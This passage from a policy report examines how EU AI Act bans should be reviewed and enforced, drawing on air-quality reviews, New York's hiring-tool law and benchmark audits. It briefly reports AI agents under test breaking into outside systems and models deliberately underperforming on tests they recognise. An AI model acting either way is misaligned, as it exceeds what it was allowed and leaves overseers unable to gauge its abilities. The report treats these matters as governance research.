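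AI companions also raise the question of what counts as harm. A widower who talks to one every evening may say he is happier, and no incident database will contain his case. Some people would count his happiness as a benefit, while others would say that a company wrongs him by selling him imitation affection, even if he never regrets it.

On this evidence, a reviewer following the procedure would probably support the ban on romantic companions for children, because children are easier to exploit and lose little if the product disappears. The reviewer would probably reject the ban on AI therapy for adults for now and ask for better data. Both results depend on how much weight the reviewer gives to adults' freedom to choose. In 2025 Illinois legislators decided the other way on therapy, banning companies from offering it through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The legislature,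 not the expert panel, should therefore make the value judgement, and the published decision should state it separately from the findings.

### Should some bans stay closed?

The procedure assumes that evidence of harm can decide whether a ban stays, but some red lines have a different basis. The Commission says the practices in Article 5 violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature". An employer that uses AI to read its staff's emotions breaks the law even if a study finds that the staff are content. If respect for a person's inner life is a right, reviewing every year whether violating it causes measurable harm treats the right as provisional. The review also obliges the people the right protects to keep defending it, possibly against companies with large research budgets.

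This objection is most persuasive for bans with no harm threshold, such as the one on emotion recognition at work. It is weaker for the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which apply only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, so evidence of harm is already part of the rule.

One reply is that, for those bans, a reviewer can leave the principle alone and examine only the wording and exceptions. For the ban on emotion recognition, a reviewer could check whether employers use the medical and safety exception to protect pilots or to monitor call-centre staff in the name of wellbeing, and recommend tighter wording if they are monitoring staff. WADA did something similar when it raised the threshold for cannabis but kept the ban on competing under its influence.

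But exceptions can undermine a principle. Governments tripled the exemptions for chlorpyrifos while announcing its global elimination. If legislators exempted pilots from a ban on emotion recognition at work one year, lorry drivers the next, and then surgeons and security guards, each exemption might be sensible, but after ten years employers could be reading the emotions of much of the workforce. Definitions can have the same effect. If a reviewer decided that "engagement" was not an emotion, schools could score pupils' attention all day without anyone amending the ban.

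The reply also assumes that someone can identify which bans express rights. A government could claim that a badly drafted ban does so in order to protect it from criticism. Most rights are also not absolute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows laws to limit them if the limits are necessary and proportionate, and courts can hardly judge that without evidence about consequences.

A legislature could reduce these risks by requiring a full vote on any new exception to a rights-based ban, and by publishing how many people the existing exceptions affect. It would still have to decide which changes affect only a ban's wording and which affect its principle. Ojanen warns that flexible, technology-neutral rules often leave such choices to standards bodies, agencies and courts, and can obscure that the choices are political.

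## How often should reviews happen, and what should trigger one early?

A yearly review suits a list of banned AI practices if the evidence it uses is only a few months old. The EU's first report used evidence nearly a year old, and publishing sooner would have helped more than reviewing twice as often. Legislators cannot rely on a timetable alone. US law has required reviews of air quality standards every five years since 1977, but the agency in charge has usually been late. A law also needs to require an early review after a serious event.

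### How old the evidence gets

Suppose a reviewer publishes a report every T months, and the newest evidence in each report is L months old at publication. By the time the next report replaces it, that evidence is L + T months old. Its average age over the cycle is L + T/2.

The European Commission ended its incident search on 31 May 2025 and published its report on 20 May 2026, so the lag (L) was just under 12 months. If reviews were yearly and had the same lag, the newest evidence available would be about 18 months old on average and up to 24 months old. The search went back to January 2024, so if the incidents were spread evenly over the period, the typical one was about 20 months old at publication.

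| Timetable | L (months) | T (months) | Average age | Worst age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's first report, yearly cycle | 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Same lag, two reports a year | 12 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Shorter lag, yearly cycle | 4 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Same lag, five-year cycle | 12 | 60 | 42 | 72 |
| Same lag, five-year cycle that takes ten | 12 | 120 | 72 | 132 |

Cutting the lag by a month lowers the average age of the evidence by a month, twice as much as cutting the interval between reviews by a month. Publishing a second report each year would lower the average age by three months. Reducing the lag from twelve months to four would lower it by eight, without another consultation. A law could therefore require the evidence cut-off, the last date from which a review takes evidence, to fall no more than four months before publication. To meet that requirement, officials would have to sort incidents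 as they came in.

Evidence becomes outdated at different rates. The Commission's interpretation that Article 5 did not cover fake nude images stayed correct until legislators changed the text, but a count of voice-cloning scams may be badly out of date within months.

### Capability and harm grow at different speeds

AI changes a great deal in 18 months. If training computation kept growing four to five times a year, the rate that Kolt and colleagues give, it would grow 8 to 11 times in 18 months and 16 to 25 times in two years. Computation is only an input to AI capability, which Mehta (2026) assumes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* doubles over a period of weeks to a few quarters. In 18 months, the average age of the evidence, capability would double twice if it doubled every nine months and six times if it doubled every three.

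Harm can grow even when a model does not improve. An app that undresses photographs does more damage when a million teenagers have it than when a thousand do. Mehta proposes a risk score that partly accounts for this. It multiplies a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many systems and users it could affect. If two models are equally autonomous, one with eight times the computation of the other but an eighth of its reach factor gets the same score. The paper reports no experiments with the score.

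A dangerous ability can also appear suddenly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark where earlier models had solved 2%. A reviewer could not have predicted the timing of that jump from an average growth rate.

For a red list, the speed at which the harm is growing is a better guide to review timing. If reports of a practice double every six months, the current figure is eight times the one in 18-month-old evidence. If they double every three years, it is only about 40% higher. No single interval will suit every practice on the list, which is a reason to combine a moderate timetable with triggers for early review.

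### A five-year deadline in practice

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants at least every five years. Congress added this cycle in 1977 as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of a bill, according to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010).

EPA's first reviews of its air quality standards were due by the end of 1980. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) that EPA had completed one of the six on time. Two more were four years late, and EPA expected to finish the other three in 1989. GAO blamed lengthy internal and external reviews, among other causes. Lack of money was probably not the whole problem, since GAO reported EPA's estimate that it had spent about $348 million on the standards since fiscal year 1978. Reviews are due every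 five years, but EPA (2018) admitted in a memo from its administrator to "routinely taking twice that time".

Lawsuits often sped up EPA's reviews of air quality standards. In October 2006 EPA set a limit on fine particles four years after its deadline, according to Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013). A federal court sent the limit back to EPA in February 2009, partly because EPA had not shown that the limit protected children and other vulnerable people with an adequate margin of safety. EPA planned a new rule for August 2011 but missed that date too. In February 2012 several states and the American Lung Association sued over the five-year deadline. EPA issued the revised standards in January 2013, partly in response to a court order and a consent agreement, according to Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015). A court order also set a date for the 2015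 ozone review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Issues in the 114th Congress* (2015).

By April 2026, five of the six reviews were overdue. The table calculates each deadline by adding five years to the date given in Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's account.

| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 |
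| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 |
| Fine particles | 2024 | 2029 |

Nobody was suing to force the five late reviews. Jenner & Block explains that environmental groups feared the results under the current administration and preferred to keep the existing limits. A right to sue over a missed deadline therefore works only if someone who can afford to sue expects to like the outcome. Campaigners might not object to a late review of AI bans under a government that wanted a shorter list.

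EPA can meet the deadline when its leaders insist. The 2018 memo made meeting it a priority, and in 2020 the agency finished its ozone review on time and kept the existing limit. But it had disbanded a specialist scientific panel that would normally have advised its staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* notes. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw Podcast* page criticised the memo for putting deadlines above "getting the science right". Critics also suspected that officials wanted to finish before President Trump's term ended, according to E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*.

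Some members of Congress want to relax the deadline. In January 2026, a House committee voted 27–23 for a bill whose sponsor, Buddy Carter, called the standards "overly strict, outdated", according to Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action* (2026). Among other changes, the bill would lengthen the review cycle from five years to ten, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of Anti-Clean Air Act, Anti-Environmental, and Other Bills* (2026). Reviewing standards half as often seems inconsistent with the complaint that they are outdated. Still, a ten-year deadline would match EPA's usual pace, and McCray and colleagues thought a cycle longer than five years might be adequate.

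Late reviews still accomplished a good deal. After 1977 EPA completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Its early limits on particles covered all visible smoke and dust. As studies linked smaller particles more closely to illness, EPA narrowed the standard to particles under 10 micrometres and later added limits for those under 2.5. Congress had also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. A known review deadline gives scientists and their funders a reason to produce evidence, even if the agency misses the deadline.

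### Few rules are built to change

The air quality programme is unusual, even with its delays. McCray and colleagues looked for US federal programmes that practised what they call planned adaptation. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for it.

The researchers collected 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, but only five qualified. The five covered air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence on how the rules had worked. The highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but staff knew of no case in which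 it had used them to change a rule.

The search was informal, covered one country and is now 16 years old, so five out of 32 is not a reliable rate. It does suggest that an announced review cycle is weak evidence that the reviews will happen. Congress or another outside body, rather than the agency itself, had typically imposed the programmes that worked.

Regular reviews also depend on funding. A scientific panel used to revise US nutrition guidelines about every five years. After its core funding ended in 1995, it had to find sponsors for each review, and the regular cycle stopped. A legislature that orders a yearly review of AI bans should therefore fund several years of reviews at once.

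### Events that could start a review

In aviation, an accident triggers a review. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. By the time of the survey, it had issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of them.

AI incidents are too common for that approach. The roughly 750 incidents that the Commission checked against the bans amount to about 44 a month. A rule requiring a review after every hundredth incident would trigger one about every ten weeks.

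Counting each practice separately would help, but it would also produce some false alarms by chance. Suppose newspapers report an average of four cases of a certain scam each month, and a law triggers a review when the monthly number reaches eight. If the cases arise independently, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one month in twenty. A regulator tracking ten such practices would get a false alarm roughly every two months. Requiring a high count three months in a row would remove nearly all of these, but a real increase would then take at least three months to trigger a review.

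A capability threshold could trigger a review before anyone is harmed. For example, a law might require a review when an AI system first breaks into a realistic test network without human help. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system or try to make it misbehave. They argue that when damage can spread through connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of extra safeguards usually grows more steadily.

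Companies can game a fixed threshold. If a review starts when a model scores 80% on a hacking test, a developer has a reason to release one that scores 79%. To address this, Mehta proposes a system modelled on Basel III, the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Safety requirements would tighten automatically as the industry's capabilities grew faster, and immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold declared in advance. The categories of risk that companies report would be reviewed at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk.

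Mehta also proposes a public index of how fast capabilities are advancing. The regulator would have to respond to it publicly but would keep the final decision. A legislature could adapt this for red lists by requiring the reviewer to open a review, or explain why not, when the index rises sharply. But Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to check, and that models may deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Capabilities could therefore cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

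A court ruling is a useful trigger when it shows that a ban does not cover what legislators thought it did. In the fine-particle case, though, EPA issued its new standards almost four years after the court's decision, so any trigger needs deadlines for both starting and finishing the review.

Petitions let outsiders raise a problem that officials have missed or would rather avoid. Since 1946, US law has allowed affected groups to ask an agency to amend a rule, and an agency that refuses to consider the request must explain why. To discourage repeat petitions, an AI law could require each one to contain evidence that the last review did not have.

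Only some changes should trigger a review. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes when aviation rechecks the software tools it uses to certify aircraft systems. If a tool changes, it must qualify again. If only its surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. Zietsman proposes similar rules for the documents that govern AI systems, including the instructions a company writes for an AI agent. Each document would state which events end its validity, when it expires even if none of them occur, and who must start the recheck.

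Legislators should not copy that default for bans, because a ban that lapsed whenever circumstances changed would in effect have a sunset clause with no fixed date. But they could use the same method for rejected proposals. A reviewer who decides against a ban could list the facts behind the decision, and a change in any of them would trigger a new review.

### The malware suggestion

In May 2025, a government suggested banning AI for malicious software, with software in mind that could harm critical infrastructure, compromise databases or threaten fundamental rights. The Commission thought other laws were sufficient, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, but it kept monitoring the issue. In summer 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into outside computer systems.

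| Trigger | Would it have reopened the question? |
|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Probably not, because the disclosed break-ins were few |
| One sufficiently serious incident | Yes, if the law counted accidents during tests |
| Capability threshold | Perhaps months earlier, if someone had tested for the ability and told the Commission |
| Court ruling | Probably not for years, because someone must first bring a case |
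| Petition with new evidence | Yes, as soon as someone filed one |

The yearly review might have missed the break-ins. If the Commission published its next report in December 2026 with the same lag as the first, the report would cover evidence only up to around the end of 2025. A cut-off four months before publication would extend that to August 2026 and include disclosures made by then.

The suggested ban would probably not have covered the break-ins, because it concerned systems "intended to develop or distribute malware" and the laboratories were testing agents with much broader uses. The wording also excludes agents that break in without using malware. The AI Act does little about systems that never leave the laboratory, and Mehta notes that purely internal tools a company never means to sell are largely outside any formal regime.

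Legislators could write a broader ban modeled on the 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images, which covers foreseeable and reproducible results where a company lacks reasonable safeguards. This wording might apply to a company that sold an agent with a known tendency to break into other people's systems. It would still miss most laboratory tests unless it also covered internal use, and it would need an exception for security firms that attack their clients' systems with permission.

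The break-ins weaken the Commission's reason for rejecting the ban. The 2013 directive deals with intentional crimes, so it suits a criminal who uses AI to write malware but is harder to apply when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. If the Commission had listed "a person intends the attack" among the facts behind its decision, the disclosures would have reopened the question immediately.

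The reviewer might then reasonably reject the malware ban again. Rules on how laboratories isolate agents during tests would address these accidents more directly than a ban on a type of product, and the AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A trigger should therefore reopen the problem and leave the reviewer free to propose a different remedy.

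### What frequent reviews cost

When reviews are frequent, reviewers often have little new to examine. The EU's first review had no enforcement cases to draw on, and even a working regulator may close few between reviews. If it closes six a year, a quarterly review will cover one or two.

Frequent consultations also tire the people who respond to them. A large company can assign a lawyer to every consultation, but a charity with three employees may manage one a year. Companies already outnumbered civil society organisations by more than two to one in the 2025 consultation, and more frequent rounds would probably widen that gap. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups avoid reopening rules partly because they fear being at a disadvantage if they have to contest them repeatedly.

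Legal uncertainty is harder to measure. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that a government may soon soften or remove, and they speculate that companies may prefer a poor rule to a changing one. A firm deciding whether to withdraw a banned product has less reason to hurry if a review in three months might lift the ban. Some officials also told the researchers that they could not afford to re-examine old rules because their budgets for new ones were already stretched.

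Much of this cost comes from reopening a rule rather than from gathering evidence about it. All five programmes in the survey kept these tasks apart, with one group assessing the evidence and another deciding whether to change the rule. An AI law could do the same and give each task its own timetable:

- The regulator publishes incident and enforcement figures every three months, without a consultation.
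- The reviewer assesses the list every year, using evidence up to four months before publication.
- The public consultation takes place every second year, unless a trigger calls for one sooner.
- After a serious incident or a petition with new evidence, the reviewer decides within 30 days whether to open a review, publishes its reasons, and finishes any review within six months.

These intervals are judgements, and a legislature should adjust them once it has seen how many petitions arrive. The six-month limit would be tight for a difficult question such as AI therapy, where the reviewer may need to commission new studies. It could then publish interim findings on time and set a date for the rest.

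## How can a regulator's enforcement performance be measured independently?

An outside reviewer can inspect some of the companies a regulator has already checked and count the breaches it missed. The regulator's own figures include only the breaches it found. The clearest example so far for an AI law is the New York State Comptroller's audit of how New York City enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies in which the city had found a total of one.

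### Checking the same 32 companies

Besides the yearly bias audit, Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential issues. According to DCI Consulting, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. The Comptroller's auditors counted issues rather than employers, so one employer could account for several.

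The auditors also looked for the cause by interviewing officials, reading the department's procedures and searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers that the department could have pursued. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither its written "Enforcement Workbook" nor the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

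The detection rate is the number of breaches the regulator found divided by all the breaches known after the re-inspection. The department had one finding, so its detection rate was about 6%, whether that finding was among the 17 (1 in 17) or a separate problem (1 in 18).

This figure is rough. Nobody has ruled on the 17 issues, and some may turn out to be lawful. If only five were real breaches, including the one the department found, its detection rate would be 20%. The department could have settled the matter by investigating all 17, but it declined and said only that it might look at some. The sample is also small. Even if all 17 were real and independent breaches, a true detection rate as high as about 29% could produce this result by chance, though the department would still be missing about seven breaches in ten.

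The choice of companies also limits the result. All 32 came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published a bias audit. The sample therefore excluded employers that used a hiring tool but published no audit, and these may well be the worst offenders.

When they and the regulator both have more findings, auditors can also use a re-inspection to estimate how many breaches both missed. Suppose a regulator finds 20 breaches, auditors who haven't seen its results find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The regulator caught 12 of the auditors' 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all breaches, its 20 findings are 40% of a total of 50. The two teams found 38 between them, so another 12 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. This method will underestimate the total if some breaches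 are obvious to every inspector and others are hidden from all of them, which is likely when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

### Complaints that never arrived

The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, a legal commentary by Cunningham and Witt (2026), reports that it received very few complaints and never checked whether its intake system was catching them. The auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with test complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

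Lost calls don't fully explain the low number of complaints. If three in four complaints were lost, people tried to make four times as many as the department received, which is still very few. Most of the people affected probably never tried to complain. To do so, a rejected applicant would have to know that software had scored them, that the law covered that software and that the employer had skipped a required step.

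The department told the Comptroller that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That is fair, since a city agency with dozens of laws to enforce has to set priorities. The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this point is weak because it seldom looked for breaches.

The regulator accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints from start to finish, monitor whether employers renew their bias audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint. Keeping these promises will improve how it handles complaints, but it may still receive very few.

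### Employers that nobody can classify

*Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, looked for evidence of compliance with Local Law 144 without using legal powers. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer, looking for what a job applicant would need. They and the researchers found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

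About 95% of the employers studied had no published audit, but the study explains why this doesn't show that they all broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might use one in a way the law doesn't cover, might have emailed its notices to candidates, or might be breaking the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would have to commission an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

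The published audits were also unrepresentative. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer might prefer to risk a city fine than to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

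The students could not demand an employer's records. The researchers believed that the department couldn't investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller later concluded that the law allowed it to. A reviewer therefore has to establish what the law allows a regulator to do before judging what it did.

Measurement would be much easier if the law required employers that buy a hiring tool but consider themselves exempt to file a one-page statement of their reasons. A reviewer could then check a random sample of those statements. The reviewer could also easily identify possible violators by looking for employers that a vendor lists as customers but that have filed neither an audit nor a statement. The cost to small businesses would be modest, and some would probably copy the wording that everyone else used.

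### What changed between two audits

The Comptroller also published an audit of how New York City's own agencies use AI in 2023, and a follow-up in 2026. These audits cover the city as a user of AI, not as a regulator, but they show what an outside office can learn by asking the same questions twice.

The first audit covered the police and the departments for children, education and buildings. None of the four had a formal policy for tracking what its tools were for or what they did, according to City & State's 2023 news report *State comptroller*. City agencies had reported 23 algorithmic tools in 2020, but the city's public list included only 16. The city had also failed to create a way for the public to complain.

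By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. It had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of its tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal complaints process. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

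The city's technology office replied that its latest yearly report, in March 2026, listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become more honest or had just bought more software. To find out, an auditor could count the AI tools in one agency's contracts and compare the total with the public list.

The follow-up can't establish how much of the progress was due to the first audit. Many governments wrote AI guidance after 2023, and New York might have done so without the audit. The missing complaints process is more informative, because the city had three years' notice of that gap. A 2025 city law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to provide a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026, but by early September the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

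### Why fines and case counts mislead

A regulator could publish five kinds of figures, and an outsider could check each of them.

| Measure | How an outsider can check it | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches detected | Re-inspect a random sample of companies the regulator has cleared | The count also rises when companies break the law more often |
| Complaints resolved | Submit test complaints and follow them to the end | A regulator can close a file without solving the problem |
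| Time to decision | Read the dates in a random sample of case files | Averages often leave out cases that are still open |
| Penalties collected | Compare the fines announced with the money received | One big case can dominate the total |
| Change in conduct | Survey a random sample of companies, then repeat it | Companies may change for reasons unrelated to enforcement |

The number of breaches a regulator finds depends on how many exist and on its chance of finding each one. If companies commit 1,000 breaches and the regulator finds 5%, it has 50 cases. If they commit 500 and it finds 10%, it still has 50 cases, even though enforcement has improved a great deal.

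Complaint totals are just as ambiguous. The same city department also enforces New York's sick leave law, which another auditor, the New York City Comptroller, has examined. Complaints under that law fell 39%, from 291 in the year to June 2020 to 178 the following year. Employers may have become more generous, but the second year fell entirely within the Covid-19 pandemic, when far fewer people were at work in some industries.

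A regulator's average time to decision can mislead if it covers only closed cases. Suppose a regulator opens ten cases in January and has closed four by the end of June. If those four took three months on average, it could truthfully report that its decisions take three months. But the other six cases have already been open for at least five months, so the typical case takes longer than three. A reviewer should also ask how long each open case has been pending.

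Penalties attract the most attention, but a reviewer should ask for them law by law, because strong enforcement of one law can hide weak enforcement of another. In September 2026 the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged breaches of the city's laws on delivery workers. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and it has a new analytics division of 36 people, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Enforcement may have been transformed for delivery workers. However, the briefing lists Local Law 144, which covers job applicants, among the laws the department enforces but names no case under it.

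A maximum fine is also hard to interpret without knowing how likely an employer is to pay it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. If an employer thought it had a 6% chance of paying that, the expected cost would be about $33,000, and a lawyer might reasonably consider a discrimination lawsuit the bigger danger.

### Measuring what companies do

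Conduct is the hardest of the five to measure, and it matters most. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that Local Law 144 had led some employers to avoid automated tools even though nobody was enforcing it. In *Null Compliance*, one company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. A count of enforcement cases would miss this effect. It is less clear whether applicants benefited, because the human recruiters who replaced the software don't have to publish their selection rates.

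For sick leave, the department examines employers' conduct directly by using payroll records to compare how much leave their staff take with the industry average. National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026) explains that the department bases its expectations on a national health study in which 46% to 63% of workers with access to paid sick leave used it. The department suspects an employer whose staff almost never take leave, even if no one has complained. Low use may just mean that a firm's staff are young and healthy, so the department looks for other evidence before it brings a charge.

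An equivalent check for hiring tools would compare vendors' customer lists with published bias audits. If a vendor had 300 customers recruiting in New York and only 20 had published an audit, the department could question the other 280 employers.

To estimate how common breaches are, a reviewer needs a random sample, because a regulator's own inspections usually target companies it already suspects. If inspectors checked 200 randomly chosen employers and found 30 in breach, the estimated breach rate would be 15%, give or take five percentage points. To be reasonably sure of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%, the reviewer would need a larger sample of about 700 employers in each survey. That is expensive for a city department, though a national regulator could afford it every few years.

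### Rating results separately from laws

Governments grade each other's enforcement against money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for this work. In what FATF calls a mutual evaluation, assessors, mostly officials from other countries, study a country's laws and case statistics, visit the country and give it two sets of marks. The marks for technical compliance cover whether the country has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations require. The marks for effectiveness cover 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors make banks manage their risks and whether prosecutors convict money launderers. Assessors rate each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low.

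Marking a government's legal framework separately from its enforcement prevents the government from hiding weak enforcement behind a well-drafted statute. For Local Law 144, New York City would score reasonably well on the framework, since it has a law, a responsible department, penalties and a written procedure, but the Comptroller's evidence suggests it would score badly on enforcement.

Mutual evaluations have the same problem as the students in New York. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors can't calculate what share the authorities catch. They have to rely partly on counts of investigations, convictions and seized assets, many of which the assessed country supplies. A government that knows when the assessors are coming can also open a few impressive cases the year before. Assessors also have some reason to be lenient if officials from neighbouring countries will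 soon evaluate their own country.

Still, the method would suit the AI Act, because authorities in 27 countries enforce the same text. If one country opened 40 cases on banned practices and a neighbour of similar size opened none, the wording of Article 5 could not explain the difference. Assessors from a third country could re-inspect a sample of companies in both countries to find out whether those in the second complied more or its authority was failing to enforce the bans.

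### The AI Act's first four months

Enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, national authorities oversee most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). By early December, the public record of enforcement consisted mostly of letters asking companies for information.

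| Measure | Public record by early December 2026 | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | Member states are expected to have designated and funded them | The number in place, with their staff and budgets |
| Information requests | First sent in late August, including to more than 30 companies about training data | Deadlines, replies, and how many were late or incomplete |
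| Complaints | Separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers | The number received and what happened to each |
| Cases and fines | Apparently no fines | The date of each step in every case |

For the first row, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports the expectation but not how many countries have met it. It also reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. A regulator needs such resources, but a well-staffed office can still miss breaches.

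The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. The five-day difference hardly matters here, but nobody can reliably measure a regulator's time to decision unless the regulator publishes its own dates.

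Some requests concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second group is a good test of conduct, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. If 24 out of 30 companies published one within three months of the letter, the AI Office would have changed the conduct of 80% of them without fining any of them. A reviewer would still have to read the summaries, since a company could comply with two vague pages.

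Safety is harder to check from outside. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission will be relying on the companies' own answers. Three civil society groups and their supporters argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office, which already has the power to evaluate models, could rerun a random sample of the safety tests that developers report and publish how often its results differed. This would be the closest equivalent to New York's re-inspection.

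The same letter urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market, which suggests that it hadn't taken these steps by late November. Four months is too short to call that a failure, because the Office has to hear a company before penalising it. But Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She may be right, since companies are deciding now how much to spend on compliance. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Fines will be rare whether that dialogue works or the Office is simply timid, so to tell which is happening, a reviewer would need to know how many of the problems the Office raised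 had been fixed, and how soon.

Even less is public about the bans in Article 5. National officials compared their experience of prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting gives no figures. In its 2028 evaluation of the AI Office, the Commission will struggle to show any change in conduct unless someone measures conduct beforehand. The European Court of Auditors (the EU's external auditor) or a group of national authorities could visit a few hundred randomly chosen call centres in 2027, record how many use software to read their employees' emotions, and repeat the visits a few years later.

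## How can evaluation standards be kept valid as AI systems change?

A test of AI systems needs an expiry date, a reserve of unpublished questions and regular error checks on a random sample of its items. Without these, people can keep trusting its scores long after they have stopped being informative. In 2026, audits found faults in about 30% of the tasks in one widely used coding test and 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics test. Written technical standards change more slowly, often on a five-year cycle, so they should describe what makes a test valid and leave the choice of test to a list that is quick to update.

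### Wrong answers and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, which came with the original programmers' fix. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each one, and AI companies then used the score to advertise new models.

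By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers check each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of those problems were faulty. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

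That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If their tests reject every reasonable solution, a model that did everything right would score at most 83.6%, so the best models were already near that limit. The actual limit may have been lower, because nobody had audited the other 362 problems.

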